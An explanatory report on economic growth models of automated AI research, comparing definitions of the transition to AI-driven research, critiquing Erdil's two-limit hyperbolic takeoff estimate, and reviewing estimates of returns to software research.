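# Modelling the transition from human-limited to AI-driven AI research

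## What is the intermediate regime, and where does it begin and end?

Forecasters and economists use growth models to estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve once AI systems help build their successors. These models usually have two clear limits. In the human-limited regime, human effort sets the pace of AI research and AI output does not feed back into it. In the AI-driven regime, AI systems do essentially all the work of improving AI. The intermediate regime, or transition, is the period between them, when AI does a growing share of the research. Some analyses, including Ege Erdil's two-limit model, leave out this period and use only the two limits.

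### AI research as a mix of tasks

AI research includes choosing ideas worth trying, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. An AI system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so AI may not automate them all at once. The automated share (f), the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, is 0 in the human-limited regime and 1 in the AI-driven regime.

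Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers how they expected the automation of AI research and development (R&D) to go. Seven of them worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, and nine were academics. Seventeen described roughly the same path, which the study divides into three stages:

1. Research speedup: AI tools make every researcher faster, but the work still waits on human oversight.
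2. Collaboration: AI handles parts of a project on its own while people keep the overall direction.
3. Full loop automation: AI systems carry out complete research cycles.

The border between speedup and collaboration is blurry. One participant pictured a tool that would make him five times faster at coding, which the study classes as speedup, and another that would make him three to five times faster, which it classes as collaboration. The stages differ in who directs the work, and speed is a poor guide to that. Fifteen participants also distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas. The expected order of automation is therefore coding first and choosing what to try last.

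This is weak evidence about what the field as a whole expects. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations and personal contacts. The interviews also date from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the early part of the same path at the company, which develops the Claude models. Staff wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that AI systems are increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Whether this will lead to full automation is disputed.

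AI may also be able to do research that companies still give to people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI R&D automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people at that point, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly. For the same reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, doubt that capability benchmarks reflect how much automation has happened. They propose other measures, such as the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital.

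### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument about AI takeoff depends on the difference between two kinds of growth. One is exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant, so the yearly gains get bigger but every doubling takes equally long. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 1% a year reaches 200 after about 70 years, 400 after another 70 and 800 after 70 more.

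Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, with the growth rate rising in proportion to the level: 1% at 100, 2% at 200, 4% at 400. The first doubling takes 50 years (fewer than 70, because the rate rises throughout), the second takes 25, and the third takes 12.5. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … is 100, so the formula goes to infinity in year 100.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a 2025 note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a simple example to show how a growth rate could rise like that. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and puts a tenth of that output back in, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once it has 400 units of input, it needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%, which is exponential growth. If output rises to 80 instead, inputs grow by 2% and the next doubling comes sooner. The note's historical example is the human population,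 which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

No real quantity reaches infinity. Physical limits eventually slow its growth, so a hyperbola can describe only one stretch of an S-shaped curve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI progress speeds up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Others use the terms more loosely. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for their interviewees as each generation of AI arriving faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth", but if each generation is a similar proportional improvement, the growth is faster than exponential. So two researchers who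 both expect an intelligence explosion may have different curves in mind.

### The idea production function

To work out which kind of growth to expect, a modeller needs a formula that connects research effort with results. A common choice is the idea production function, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In the form that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives, with S for software, it is:

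growth rate of S = (1/S) · dS/dt = θ · I^λ · S^(−β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. For a sense of what S measures, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time it takes to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The two exponents do the interesting work:

- λ (lambda) governs what extra effort buys at a given moment. With λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. With λ = 0.5, it gives only about 1.4 times the growth rate, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
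- β (beta) governs how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort can buy.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort I and software S both grow exponentially, S grows r times as fast as I, because the growth rate of S stays constant only if S^β grows as fast as I^λ. With r = 1.5 and effort growing by 10% a year, software efficiency grows by 15% a year.

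In the human-limited regime, I is set outside the formula by how many people the companies hire. If hiring stops and β is above zero, software growth keeps slowing. In the AI-driven regime, better software raises I itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* has the plainest version of this loop, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If effort rises in exact proportion to S, then I^λ becomes a constant times S^λ, and the growth rate of software becomes a constant times S^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β (so r is above 1), the growth rate rises with S and growth is hyperbolic. When the two are equal, growth is exponential, and when λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as S rises.

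During the transition, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by between 0% and 1%. That percentage is the feedback elasticity, ε, which is 0 in the human-limited regime and 1 in the simplest AI-driven regime. The idea production function doesn't specify how ε gets from 0 to 1, so each modeller has to add a rule for that, and the published models differ mostly in this rule.

### Where the transition begins and ends

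Automation comes gradually, so any start or end date depends on where someone draws the line, and people have drawn it in different places. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares how much extra AIs and extra humans would each add to the pace of research. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) counts the tasks that AI could take over. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks how much faster a company's staff would have to work to match the help they get from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a single point, the "crossover", instead of a period. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book, discusses the crossover at length.

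| Proposal | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The effect of 1% more AIs on the pace of progress first exceeds 1/10 of the effect of 1% more humans | The same ratio exceeds 9/10 |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020 | AI could readily automate 100% of them |
| Greenblatt | AI help is worth as much as staff who work three times as fast | AI outclasses top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks |
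| Bostrom's crossover | One point only: from here on, the system's own work does more to improve it than outside work does | No separate end |

Forethought's window is the easiest to put into a growth model because it uses elasticities, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The note concedes that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but the upper one also seems too low. At a ratio of 9/10, an extra 1% of AIs still helps slightly less than an extra 1% of humans, so AI accounts for only about 47% of their combined effect. That looks more like the middle of the transition than its end, and it doesn't fit the note's description of an AI-driven era in which AI does almost all the work. A 90% share of the combined effect would fit much better. The ratio also leaves out speed, and the note acknowledges that progress could become 2 times or 100 times as fast over the same window.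 Finally, the ratio is hard to observe from outside, because companies don't add AIs while holding everything else constant.

Davidson's window is more concrete. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. To readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of all the people who do it. He calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary", but chose it over 5%, which a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could reach, and over 50%, by which point AI might already be transforming the economy. He also considered defining the window by economic growth, from 5% to 30% a year, but noted that bottlenecks could hold back GDP while AI capabilities rose sharply.

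Davidson acknowledges that counting tasks has weaknesses. The percentage AI can do is hard to measure in practice, the list of tasks changes as new ones appear, and the answer depends on how much the AI is allowed to cost. A bigger problem for modelling AI research is that his main window covers the whole economy. If AI research is much easier to automate than average work, AI may already do most of it when the window opens. For this reason, he reports separate durations for tasks in software and hardware R&D.

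Greenblatt's definition is closer to the research itself. In it, AI accelerates R&D labour by a factor of three if it is as useful to the company as having its employees work three times faster, assuming the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. This factor is the labour multiplier. The progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress as a whole runs with AI's help, is smaller. Greenblatt's rough estimate assumes that two fifths of progress comes from software and that shortages of computing power remove a quarter of the extra speed. With labour three times as fast, software progress is then 2.5 times as fast, and overall progress is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast. He prefers to track labour because people who agree about an AI's abilities can still disagree about computing power. However, his starting point alone does not show how fast AI is improving.

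A commenter on the post raised a harder problem. Companies train reasoning models partly with data and grades from other AIs, which staff might not be able to replace merely by working twice as fast. By the original definition, an ordinary 2025 model might therefore already have passed a factor of two, which is clearly not what Greenblatt meant. He replied that he counts only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this makes the definition less precise. The commenter pointed out that the narrower definition could also largely miss an AI that is mediocre at ordinary staff work but superb at mass-producing training environments, even if that AI set off very fast progress.

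Greenblatt's window ends some way past the end of the transition. His endpoint requires AI to beat top experts, including those outside AI, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. Full automation of AI research probably comes earlier. He later wished he had added it as a separate level called Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a name from the scenario *AI 2027*.

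Bostrom defines the crossover with a formula much like the idea production function, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. After the crossover, most of that effort comes from the system itself. This point is hard to locate. *Superintelligence 6* tries to do so using Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google is therefore nowhere near crossover, even though it uses its own product every day. The example also shows that the feedback doesn't begin at the crossover, but is there from the start and changes only in strength.

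The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler made much the same objection to any sharp line. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises him as saying that self-improvement is a continuum, from the whole world working on a system to a system that improves only itself. On that view, every proposal in the table marks a stretch or a point on one scale, and anyone who asks whether the transition has started needs to say which proposal they are using. For example, AI could pass Greenblatt's threefold mark while people still did more than half of the work Bostrom counts.

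### Three transitions instead of one

AI can improve AI by more than one route. Forethought separates three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better training data and better ways to use a finished model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and does the research behind the machines that make them.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

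Each loop has its own delay between an improvement and its benefit. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller refinements to an existing model take much less. It takes many months to get a better chip design into factories and produce a useful stock of the new chips. A new chip factory takes years. These delays would limit the speed of each loop even if AI did all the thinking.

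The tasks differ too. Software research is entirely virtual, its range of tasks is fairly narrow, there is a lot of data about it online, and the experts AI could learn from already work at the AI companies. Chip technology, as Forethought defines it, is also virtual, but its tasks are more varied and there is much less data online. Chip production is mostly physical work, and collecting data for it in the real world is slow. Forethought concludes that the transition could be most sudden in software and least sudden in chip production. It labels the note as rough, and the ranking rests more on this reasoning than on measurements, though the physical delays are hard to dispute.

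AI research could reach the AI-driven regime in software while people still set the pace in chip factories, and f and ε can differ between loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network of research sectors that feed one another. In one of its simulations, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes explosive.

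Even within software, progress may be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, than where it takes many, such as designing a new model architecture. If overall efficiency depends on both kinds of work, rapid gains in one lead to a growth spurt that stalls until AI can also speed up the other.

The loops also affect each other's timing. Forethought expects the software loop to start first. If that loop quickly makes AI much more capable, AI could suddenly take over chip design and factory work, and might shorten the delays in those loops too.

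## What can the two limiting cases tell us on their own?

Ege Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), an essay written for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, studies AI takeoff using only the two limits. Erdil expected a transition between them and thought its length mattered, but he argued that the limits contain a good deal of information about the parameters. He used one exponent and a few business statistics for 2021 to calculate that growth would go to infinity about eight months after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can substitute for human effort.

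### Two laws with the same parameters

Erdil measures everything against gross world product (GWP), the value of what the world produces in a year, at its level when he wrote. On that scale, A is the yearly output that AI systems can generate and I is the yearly investment in improving them. His two laws for how fast A rises are:

- human-limited regime: dA/dt = k · I^(1+b)
- AI-driven regime: dA/dt = k · (A + I)^(1+b)

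(The essay has r and B in place of k and b, and x and f in place of A and I.)

In the human-limited law, A does not appear on the right-hand side, so each year's gain depends only on what people invest. Constant investment raises A by the same amount every year. Doubling investment more than doubles the gain whenever b is above zero. With b = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8 times as large (2^1.5). Unlike the idea production function, Erdil's law has no β to slow progress as AI improves.

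In the AI-driven law, AI output counts as research effort alongside human investment, dollar for dollar. Erdil then merges the two into one quantity, A, which gives dA/dt = k · A^(1+b). Here A stands for all the resources that go into improving AI, whether AI systems or people supply them, so it can start out large on the day AGI arrives, even though AI software revenue was only about 0.05% of GWP in 2021.

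Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k · A^b. So k is the growth rate when A equals one year's GWP, and b says how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If A starts at A0, its later path is

A(t) = (A0^(−b) − b · k · t)^(−1/b)

and it goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, which happens after

time to singularity = 1 / (b · k · A0^b)

Any positive b leads to a singularity, so Erdil assumed a singularity when he chose the formula. He estimated only how long it would take, and for that he needed values for b, k and A0.

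### An exponent from 12,000 years of growth

The value of b comes from economic history. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a similar formula to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the growth rate of the economy is a constant times GWP^b, plus a small term for depreciation and a random shock. His preferred estimate of b is 0.552 (standard error 0.049), so when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate rises by about 47%. Other versions of the data gave values from 0.43 to 0.63. Erdil rounded b to 0.5.

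The oldest figures are very rough. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The roughness doesn't matter much. When he shrank or enlarged the old figures by as much as a factor of 2.7, b came out at 0.49 or 0.62.

The recent figures are a bigger worry. In Roodman's own data, GWP grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s but by only 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019, when the economy was several times larger. Those decades on their own would give an exponent below zero. His preferred fit implies growth of about 7% in 2019, but the actual figure was 2.9%. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, growth was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history. Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), concedes that the model is not flexible enough for events as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. So although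 0.5 is a fair summary of the whole period, it does not describe the decades that produced AI well.

Erdil argues separately that b can't be much higher. If the world economy grew by 0.1% a year around 1 CE, the formula puts the singularity 1000/b years later. That would be around the year 1000 if b = 1 and around 2000 if b = 0.5, which is already a little early.

Erdil argues that the exponent b from human history might also apply to AI and many other self-improving systems, including much faster ones, because b has no units. If all of human history had run a thousand times faster, k would be a thousand times larger and b would be the same. The point about units is correct, but it shows only that speeding up one system leaves its exponent unchanged, not that different systems share an exponent. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who then had more ideas. The AI loop runs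 through chips and software, and its exponent could be higher or lower.

### A rate from the AI market of 2021

Erdil calls k the "slippery part". He treats 2021 as a year in the human-limited regime, looks up how much AI output rose and how much people invested, and solves for k.

For output he used revenue from AI software. Gartner (2021), a market research firm, forecast $62.5 billion for 2022, up 21.3% on 2021, which works out at a rise of about $11 billion. Erdil rounded this to a rise from $50 billion to $60 billion. For investment he had several figures that measure different things: $77.5 billion of total AI investment in 2021, over $75 billion put into AI startups in 2020, and his own estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion spent on training large models in 2021. He settled on $100 billion. GWP was close to $100 trillion (the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has $98.4 trillion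 for 2021), so in shares of GWP:

- A rose from 0.0005 to 0.0006, a gain of 0.0001 in a year
- I was 0.001
- 0.0001 = k · 0.001^1.5, so k ≈ 3.2

For comparison, Erdil reports that Roodman's fit to human history corresponds to a k of about 0.05 in the same units. This is roughly right, since the four versions of the fit give values between 0.04 and 0.09. AI would then improve about 40 to 70 times as fast as human civilisation at the same size, a little less than the two orders of magnitude Erdil mentions.

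### Eight months

For the simplest case, Erdil supposed that AGI arrived at once and that the world spent all of its GWP on improving it, so that A0 = 1. He rounded k down to 3. The time to singularity is then 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. The first doubling of output takes about 70 days, the second 50 and the third 36, and the full series of doublings adds up to the same eight months.

He took this as moderately strong evidence against a takeoff that lasts only about a month, at least if AGI comes soon. Even if the switch from one law to the other is abrupt, growth takes time to build up.

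Erdil himself called the assumption behind A0 = 1 "fishy", because if the world tried to spend everything on AI, the prices of chips, electricity and skilled labour would rise sharply and the money would buy far less than calculated. He thought the practical maximum was 10% to 20% of GWP. With k = 3.2, the time to singularity is then 2 years at 10% and 17 months at 20%. He preferred to apply the eight-month figure to a later world, in which the economy has doubled two or three times and 10% to 20% of it is as much as all of GWP in 2022. He dated that world to between 2060 and 2080, in line with Metaculus's AGI forecasts at the time.

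This is also why, in the model, later AGI means faster takeoff. A larger economy can put more into improving AI from the first day, so A0 is larger and the growth rate starts higher. With b = 0.5, each doubling of GWP cuts the time to singularity by 29%. At 3% annual growth, GWP takes about 23 years to double, so waiting that long would shorten a two-year takeoff by only seven months. This also assumes that growth in the rest of the economy makes AI research proportionally easier to expand, which is not obvious if the growth is in housing or health care.

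Erdil then replaced the single values with ranges and sampled from them:

| Size of the economy when AGI arrives | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's own range | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
| Range matched to Metaculus forecasts | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years |

Erdil's three-month median applies to AGI arriving in a far richer world. In his range, the median economy when AGI arrives is about 90 times as large as in 2022, with about 7% of it going into AI. If AGI had arrived in the 2022 economy with the same 7%, his formula would give about 2.6 years. His headline range is therefore unsuitable for forecasts in which AGI arrives within a few years.

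### How far the answer moves with b

The value of k depends heavily on the exponent b. In 2021, $100 billion of investment accompanied a $10 billion rise in yearly AI output, a ratio of 0.1. To reach the AI-driven regime, Erdil had to extrapolate this relationship from an input of 0.001 of GWP to an input of 1, a factor of 1,000, which gives k = 0.1 × 1000^b. If b were zero, k would be 0.1, and the AI-driven law would give steady growth of 10% a year, with a doubling every seven years and no singularity.

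The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, with the same 2021 data and without rounding k.

| b | k | Singularity, all of GWP spent | First doubling of output | Singularity, 10% of GWP spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 years | 9.5 months | 8.4 years |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 19 months | 4.6 months | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 months | 68 days | 2.0 years |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 96 days | 33 days | 13 months |
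| 0.7 | 12.6 | 41 days | 16 days | 7 months |

Raising the exponent, b, from 0.3 to 0.7 shortens the time to singularity by a factor of 37. Even within Roodman's range of 0.43 to 0.63, the time falls from 14 months to 75 days, and his preferred value of 0.552 gives just under five months. Erdil's case against a one-month takeoff holds only if b is below about 0.74. Roodman's standard error suggests that it is, but that error measures only how well the curve fits human history, and the larger uncertainty is whether AI follows the same curve.

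Erdil's sampling allows for part of this. He gave b a standard deviation of 0.1 and let k vary by a factor of three in either direction. But he drew the two independently, although his method calculates one from the other. A modeller who raises b from 0.5 to 0.6 and keeps the 2021 data must also double k.

The *human-limited* law uses the same k and b, so it can also be applied to a world that spends all of GWP on AI research. In that world, AI output would rise from almost nothing to the size of the whole economy in under four months, with people doing all the research. Few people would believe this, since training enough researchers and building the chip factories would take years. Yet the eight-month result extrapolates the same curve over the same range. Most of the jump in speed in Erdil's calculation comes from raising the research budget a thousandfold, and AGI then lets the growth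 feed on itself. If the budget had stayed at 0.1% of GWP when AGI arrived, the time to singularity would have been 20 years.

### The same sum with figures for 2025

The 2021 figures are out of date, and more recent ones allow a rough check. Gartner (2026) estimates that spending on AI software was $282.9 billion in 2025 and forecasts that it will rise by $170 billion to $453.2 billion in 2026. Corporate AI investment was $252.3 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), and more than doubled in 2025, according to its *AI Index Report 2026*. The newsletter AI to ROI, which quotes the 2026 report, gives the 2025 total as $581.7 billion. GWP in 2025 was $118.2 trillion, according to the IMF.

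With b = 0.5, these figures give k ≈ 4.2 and a time to singularity of just under six months if all of GWP goes into AI. That is surprisingly close to the 2021 result, given that the yearly rise in revenue is about 17 times as large. Comparing the two dates also gives a crude estimate of b from AI data alone. Investment rose about fivefold as a share of GWP and the yearly gain in output about fourteenfold, which fits b ≈ 0.67. Replacing Erdil's $100 billion for 2021 with the $77.5 billion he also cites lowers the estimate to 0.44.

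This agreement is weak evidence. Gartner may have changed its definition of AI software since 2021. Stanford's investment figure includes mergers and acquisitions, which move money between owners without improving any AI system. Investors also put money into AI because they see revenue rising, so investment and revenue would rise together even if b were zero. AI agents were already writing code at AI companies by 2025, so a value of k measured then includes some of the feedback that the human-limited law leaves out.

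The choice of category matters more than the choice of year. Gartner lists spending on AI models separately, and it rises from $15.5 billion to $32.6 billion. With that as the measure of output and the same corporate investment, k falls to 0.4 and the time to singularity becomes 4.8 years. With AI software as the output and Gartner's AI infrastructure spending of $975.6 billion as the investment, the time is about a year. The two-limit model gives no basis for choosing between these estimates, because no market statistic exactly matches A or I.

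### A dollar of AI for a dollar of people

Both laws have the same k and b, and the full AI-driven law adds A to I. This is equivalent to assuming that a dollar of AI output does as much for AI progress as a dollar of human investment. Erdil needs this assumption because he has no data from the AI-driven regime and has to get k from the human-limited one.

The assumption that k is the same in both regimes could easily be wrong. If a dollar of AI work did as much research as two dollars of human investment, progress under the AI-driven law would be 2^1.5 times as fast, and the 7.6 months would shrink to 2.7. If it did only half as much, because the AI lacked good judgement about which experiments to run, the time would stretch to 21 months. Erdil's case for fast takeoff starts from the observation that AI is much easier to improve than people. He points out that a billion dollars can't make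 a mathematician's brain run twice as fast, but would speed up any existing AI system enormously. That is a reason to expect k to be different in the AI-driven regime, and probably higher.

The exponent b could also change. In the human-limited regime, it describes what happens when companies spend more on staff and chips, but in the AI-driven regime it also has to describe what happens when the researchers become more numerous and more capable. Whether the returns to human research carry over to AI research is an empirical question, and using the same parameters in both limiting formulas assumes that they do.

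### What readers of the essay objected to

One commenter disputed Erdil's estimate of training costs. Erdil had used a rule from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, that creating a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and concluded that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The commenter recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the total at around $20 million, and said that Cotra's multiplier came from an older style of research. For GPT-3, OpenAI had trained a series of tiny models to learn how performance changes with size and then done one big run, which accounted for most of the computing cost. The commenter thought a multiplier of 2 or 3 would be more sensible, and that on that basis AI models were already earning more than they cost.

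Erdil accepted that he should have asked the commenter before publishing, though $20 million still seemed low to him once researchers' time was included. He added that a factor of three would not change much. He was right about GPT-3, because its cost never enters the calculation of k. But the same error in the $100 billion investment figure would have mattered a lot, because the formula raises investment to the power 1.5. If the true figure were a third as large, k would be five times as large and the singularity would come in about six weeks.

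He also said he used such broad figures partly because the list he would have preferred, of all large models with their costs and revenues, did not exist. He also thought hyperbolic laws work better for total investment in a field, since even a small project benefits from the work around it. This is reasonable, but k still depends on how broadly AI is defined. If AI is defined so narrowly that both the investment and the revenue gain are a tenth as large, the ratio between them stays at 0.1, but k rises by a factor of 3.2 because the calculation extrapolates further.

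Another objection relied on Amdahl's law, the rule that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. A program that spends a tenth of its time on steps that must run one after another can never run more than ten times faster, however many processors it gets. The commenter therefore doubted that an AGI could grow simply by acquiring more chips.

Erdil agreed that the law applies, but his k for AI was only one to two orders of magnitude above the value for human civilisation, which suggested to him that it already reflected such obstacles. He added that researchers can redesign AI systems to run more of the work in parallel, as they did when they replaced recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time, with transformers, which process many words at once.

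The example of transformers is good, but the point about k is weaker. A k measured in 2021 reflects the obstacles that AI research faced when it used 0.1% of GWP. The concern from Amdahl's law is about a much larger scale, where the model relies on b, which makes each further dollar *more* productive.

The commenter also questioned whether human work holds back chip production, since labour makes up only 20% to 30% of the cost of running a modern chip factory. Erdil answered with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which each input keeps a constant share of total cost. Under that formula, labour would still make up about a quarter of the cost even if machines became plentiful and a shortage of people were the only thing limiting output. The commenter conceded that a small share of the cost does not prove that an input is unimportant.

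The same reasoning counts against Erdil's AI-driven law on the other side of the transition. Once AI does the research, some other input with a small share of the cost today, such as electricity or a rare machine tool, could determine how fast research proceeds. Erdil assumes that anything A can buy grows along with A, so his law leaves out such an input.

### The missing middle

The eight months begin on the day AGI arrives, when the model switches from one law to the other. If AI takes over research gradually, the switch doesn't happen on a single day. AI output would already be growing faster before the last research task was automated, so some of the growth that comes after AGI in the model would come before it. How much depends on how long the transition lasts and how quickly the feedback strengthens, neither of which can be calculated from k and b.

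The two limiting cases don't determine how long the transition takes, because an overnight switch and a twenty-year switch have the same limits. Erdil acknowledged that he had "arguably ignored the most interesting question" of how to estimate what happens in the intermediate regime. In the same essay, he sketched a smooth version in which a rising exponent shifts research from people to AI, but he thought he had far too little data to estimate how fast the exponent would rise.

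## Can the record of human-led research predict fully automated research?

Under Erdil's formula, any positive exponent leads to runaway growth, and only the date is uncertain. A second kind of limiting-case analysis uses research effort instead of money. Modellers estimate the returns to research, r, from years when people did all the work, then replace the people with AI systems in the model. Progress can then either speed up or slow down.

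### Reading r from past growth

In the idea production function, software grows at the rate g = θ · I^λ · S^(−β). Suppose research effort I grows at a constant rate n because companies keep hiring. I^λ then grows at the rate λn, and S^β grows at the rate βg, so g itself changes at the proportional rate

(1/g) · dg/dt = λn − βg

When g is above λn/β, the right-hand side is negative and g falls, while below that value g rises. Software growth therefore settles at λn/β, which is r · n, so a modeller can find r by dividing g by n.

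Settling is slow when effort grows slowly, because close to the settled rate, the remaining gap halves every 0.69/(λn) years. *Estimating Idea Production*, which Erdil wrote with two colleagues at Epoch AI, includes an example of the error this can cause. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4, but a statistical fit to 255 data points gives 0.825. With the fitted λ of 0.39, the gap would take almost eight years to halve, so 11 years of data are too few for simple division to work.

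### Putting AI in the researchers' place

In the AI-driven regime with a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The difference λ − β corresponds to Erdil's exponent b, so with λ = 1, his b of 0.5 gives r = 2.

The ratio r alone determines whether progress accelerates or slows, but the pace depends on both exponents, because each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With r = 3 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the formula goes to infinity after 2.7 months. With r = 3 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and if the first again takes a month, the formula goes to infinity after 4.8 months.

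Past data are much better for estimating the ratio of λ to β than for estimating the two exponents separately. When effort and software both grow exponentially, a modeller can learn only g/n from them. *Estimating Idea Production* illustrates the problem with data on American researchers and productivity from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so for separating λ from β, 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations.

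### Estimates from five kinds of software

The same survey estimated r for several kinds of software:

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
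| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | 15 months | 0.83 (best fit) | standard error 0.15 |

For the first four fields, the input is the number of people who published papers on the subject. The output is a single average growth rate, which can't determine several parameters at once. *Estimating Idea Production* therefore combined it with a very loose starting assumption about r (a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5). That growth rate narrowed the range a great deal, but a single observation can't show whether the formula fits the field. Chess is the only field in the table with enough data to test the fit. Its r is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

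Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later analysis for Epoch AI, applied the paper-counting method to language models. Their central estimate of r was above 1 and higher than the estimates for vision or reinforcement learning, again with wide uncertainty.

### From past returns to a forecast

Eth and Davidson (2025) used these numbers in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to ask what would happen if AI could do all AI R&D while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They gave the vision estimate more weight than the other four. Modern AI relies on deep learning, as the vision systems did, but the chess, logic and linear programming software mostly did not. The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in training data rather than in computing power.

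They also tried a rougher check on computer science as a whole. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

They then adjusted the estimates by judgement:

- Better training algorithms combine with improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. This might raise r by up to a factor of two.
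- New abilities matter as well as cheaper versions of old ones, which might plausibly double r again. At this point their best guess is about 1 to 4.
- Past researchers had more and more chips for their experiments, and AI researchers with a fixed stock would not. This brings the range down to about 0.5 to 2.

Eth and Davidson put the probability of accelerating progress at between 30% and 60% if hardware stayed fixed and people did nothing to prevent it. Forethought puts it at about 50% and cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r = 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. So r could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

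The upward adjustments are the weakest part of this estimate. They include new kinds of output, such as better fine-tuning, without counting the people who produced it. If the number of people working on fine-tuning grew faster than the number working on vision, counting them would lower r again. Together the two adjustments could multiply r by four, a larger factor than the one separating the median from either end of the vision range.

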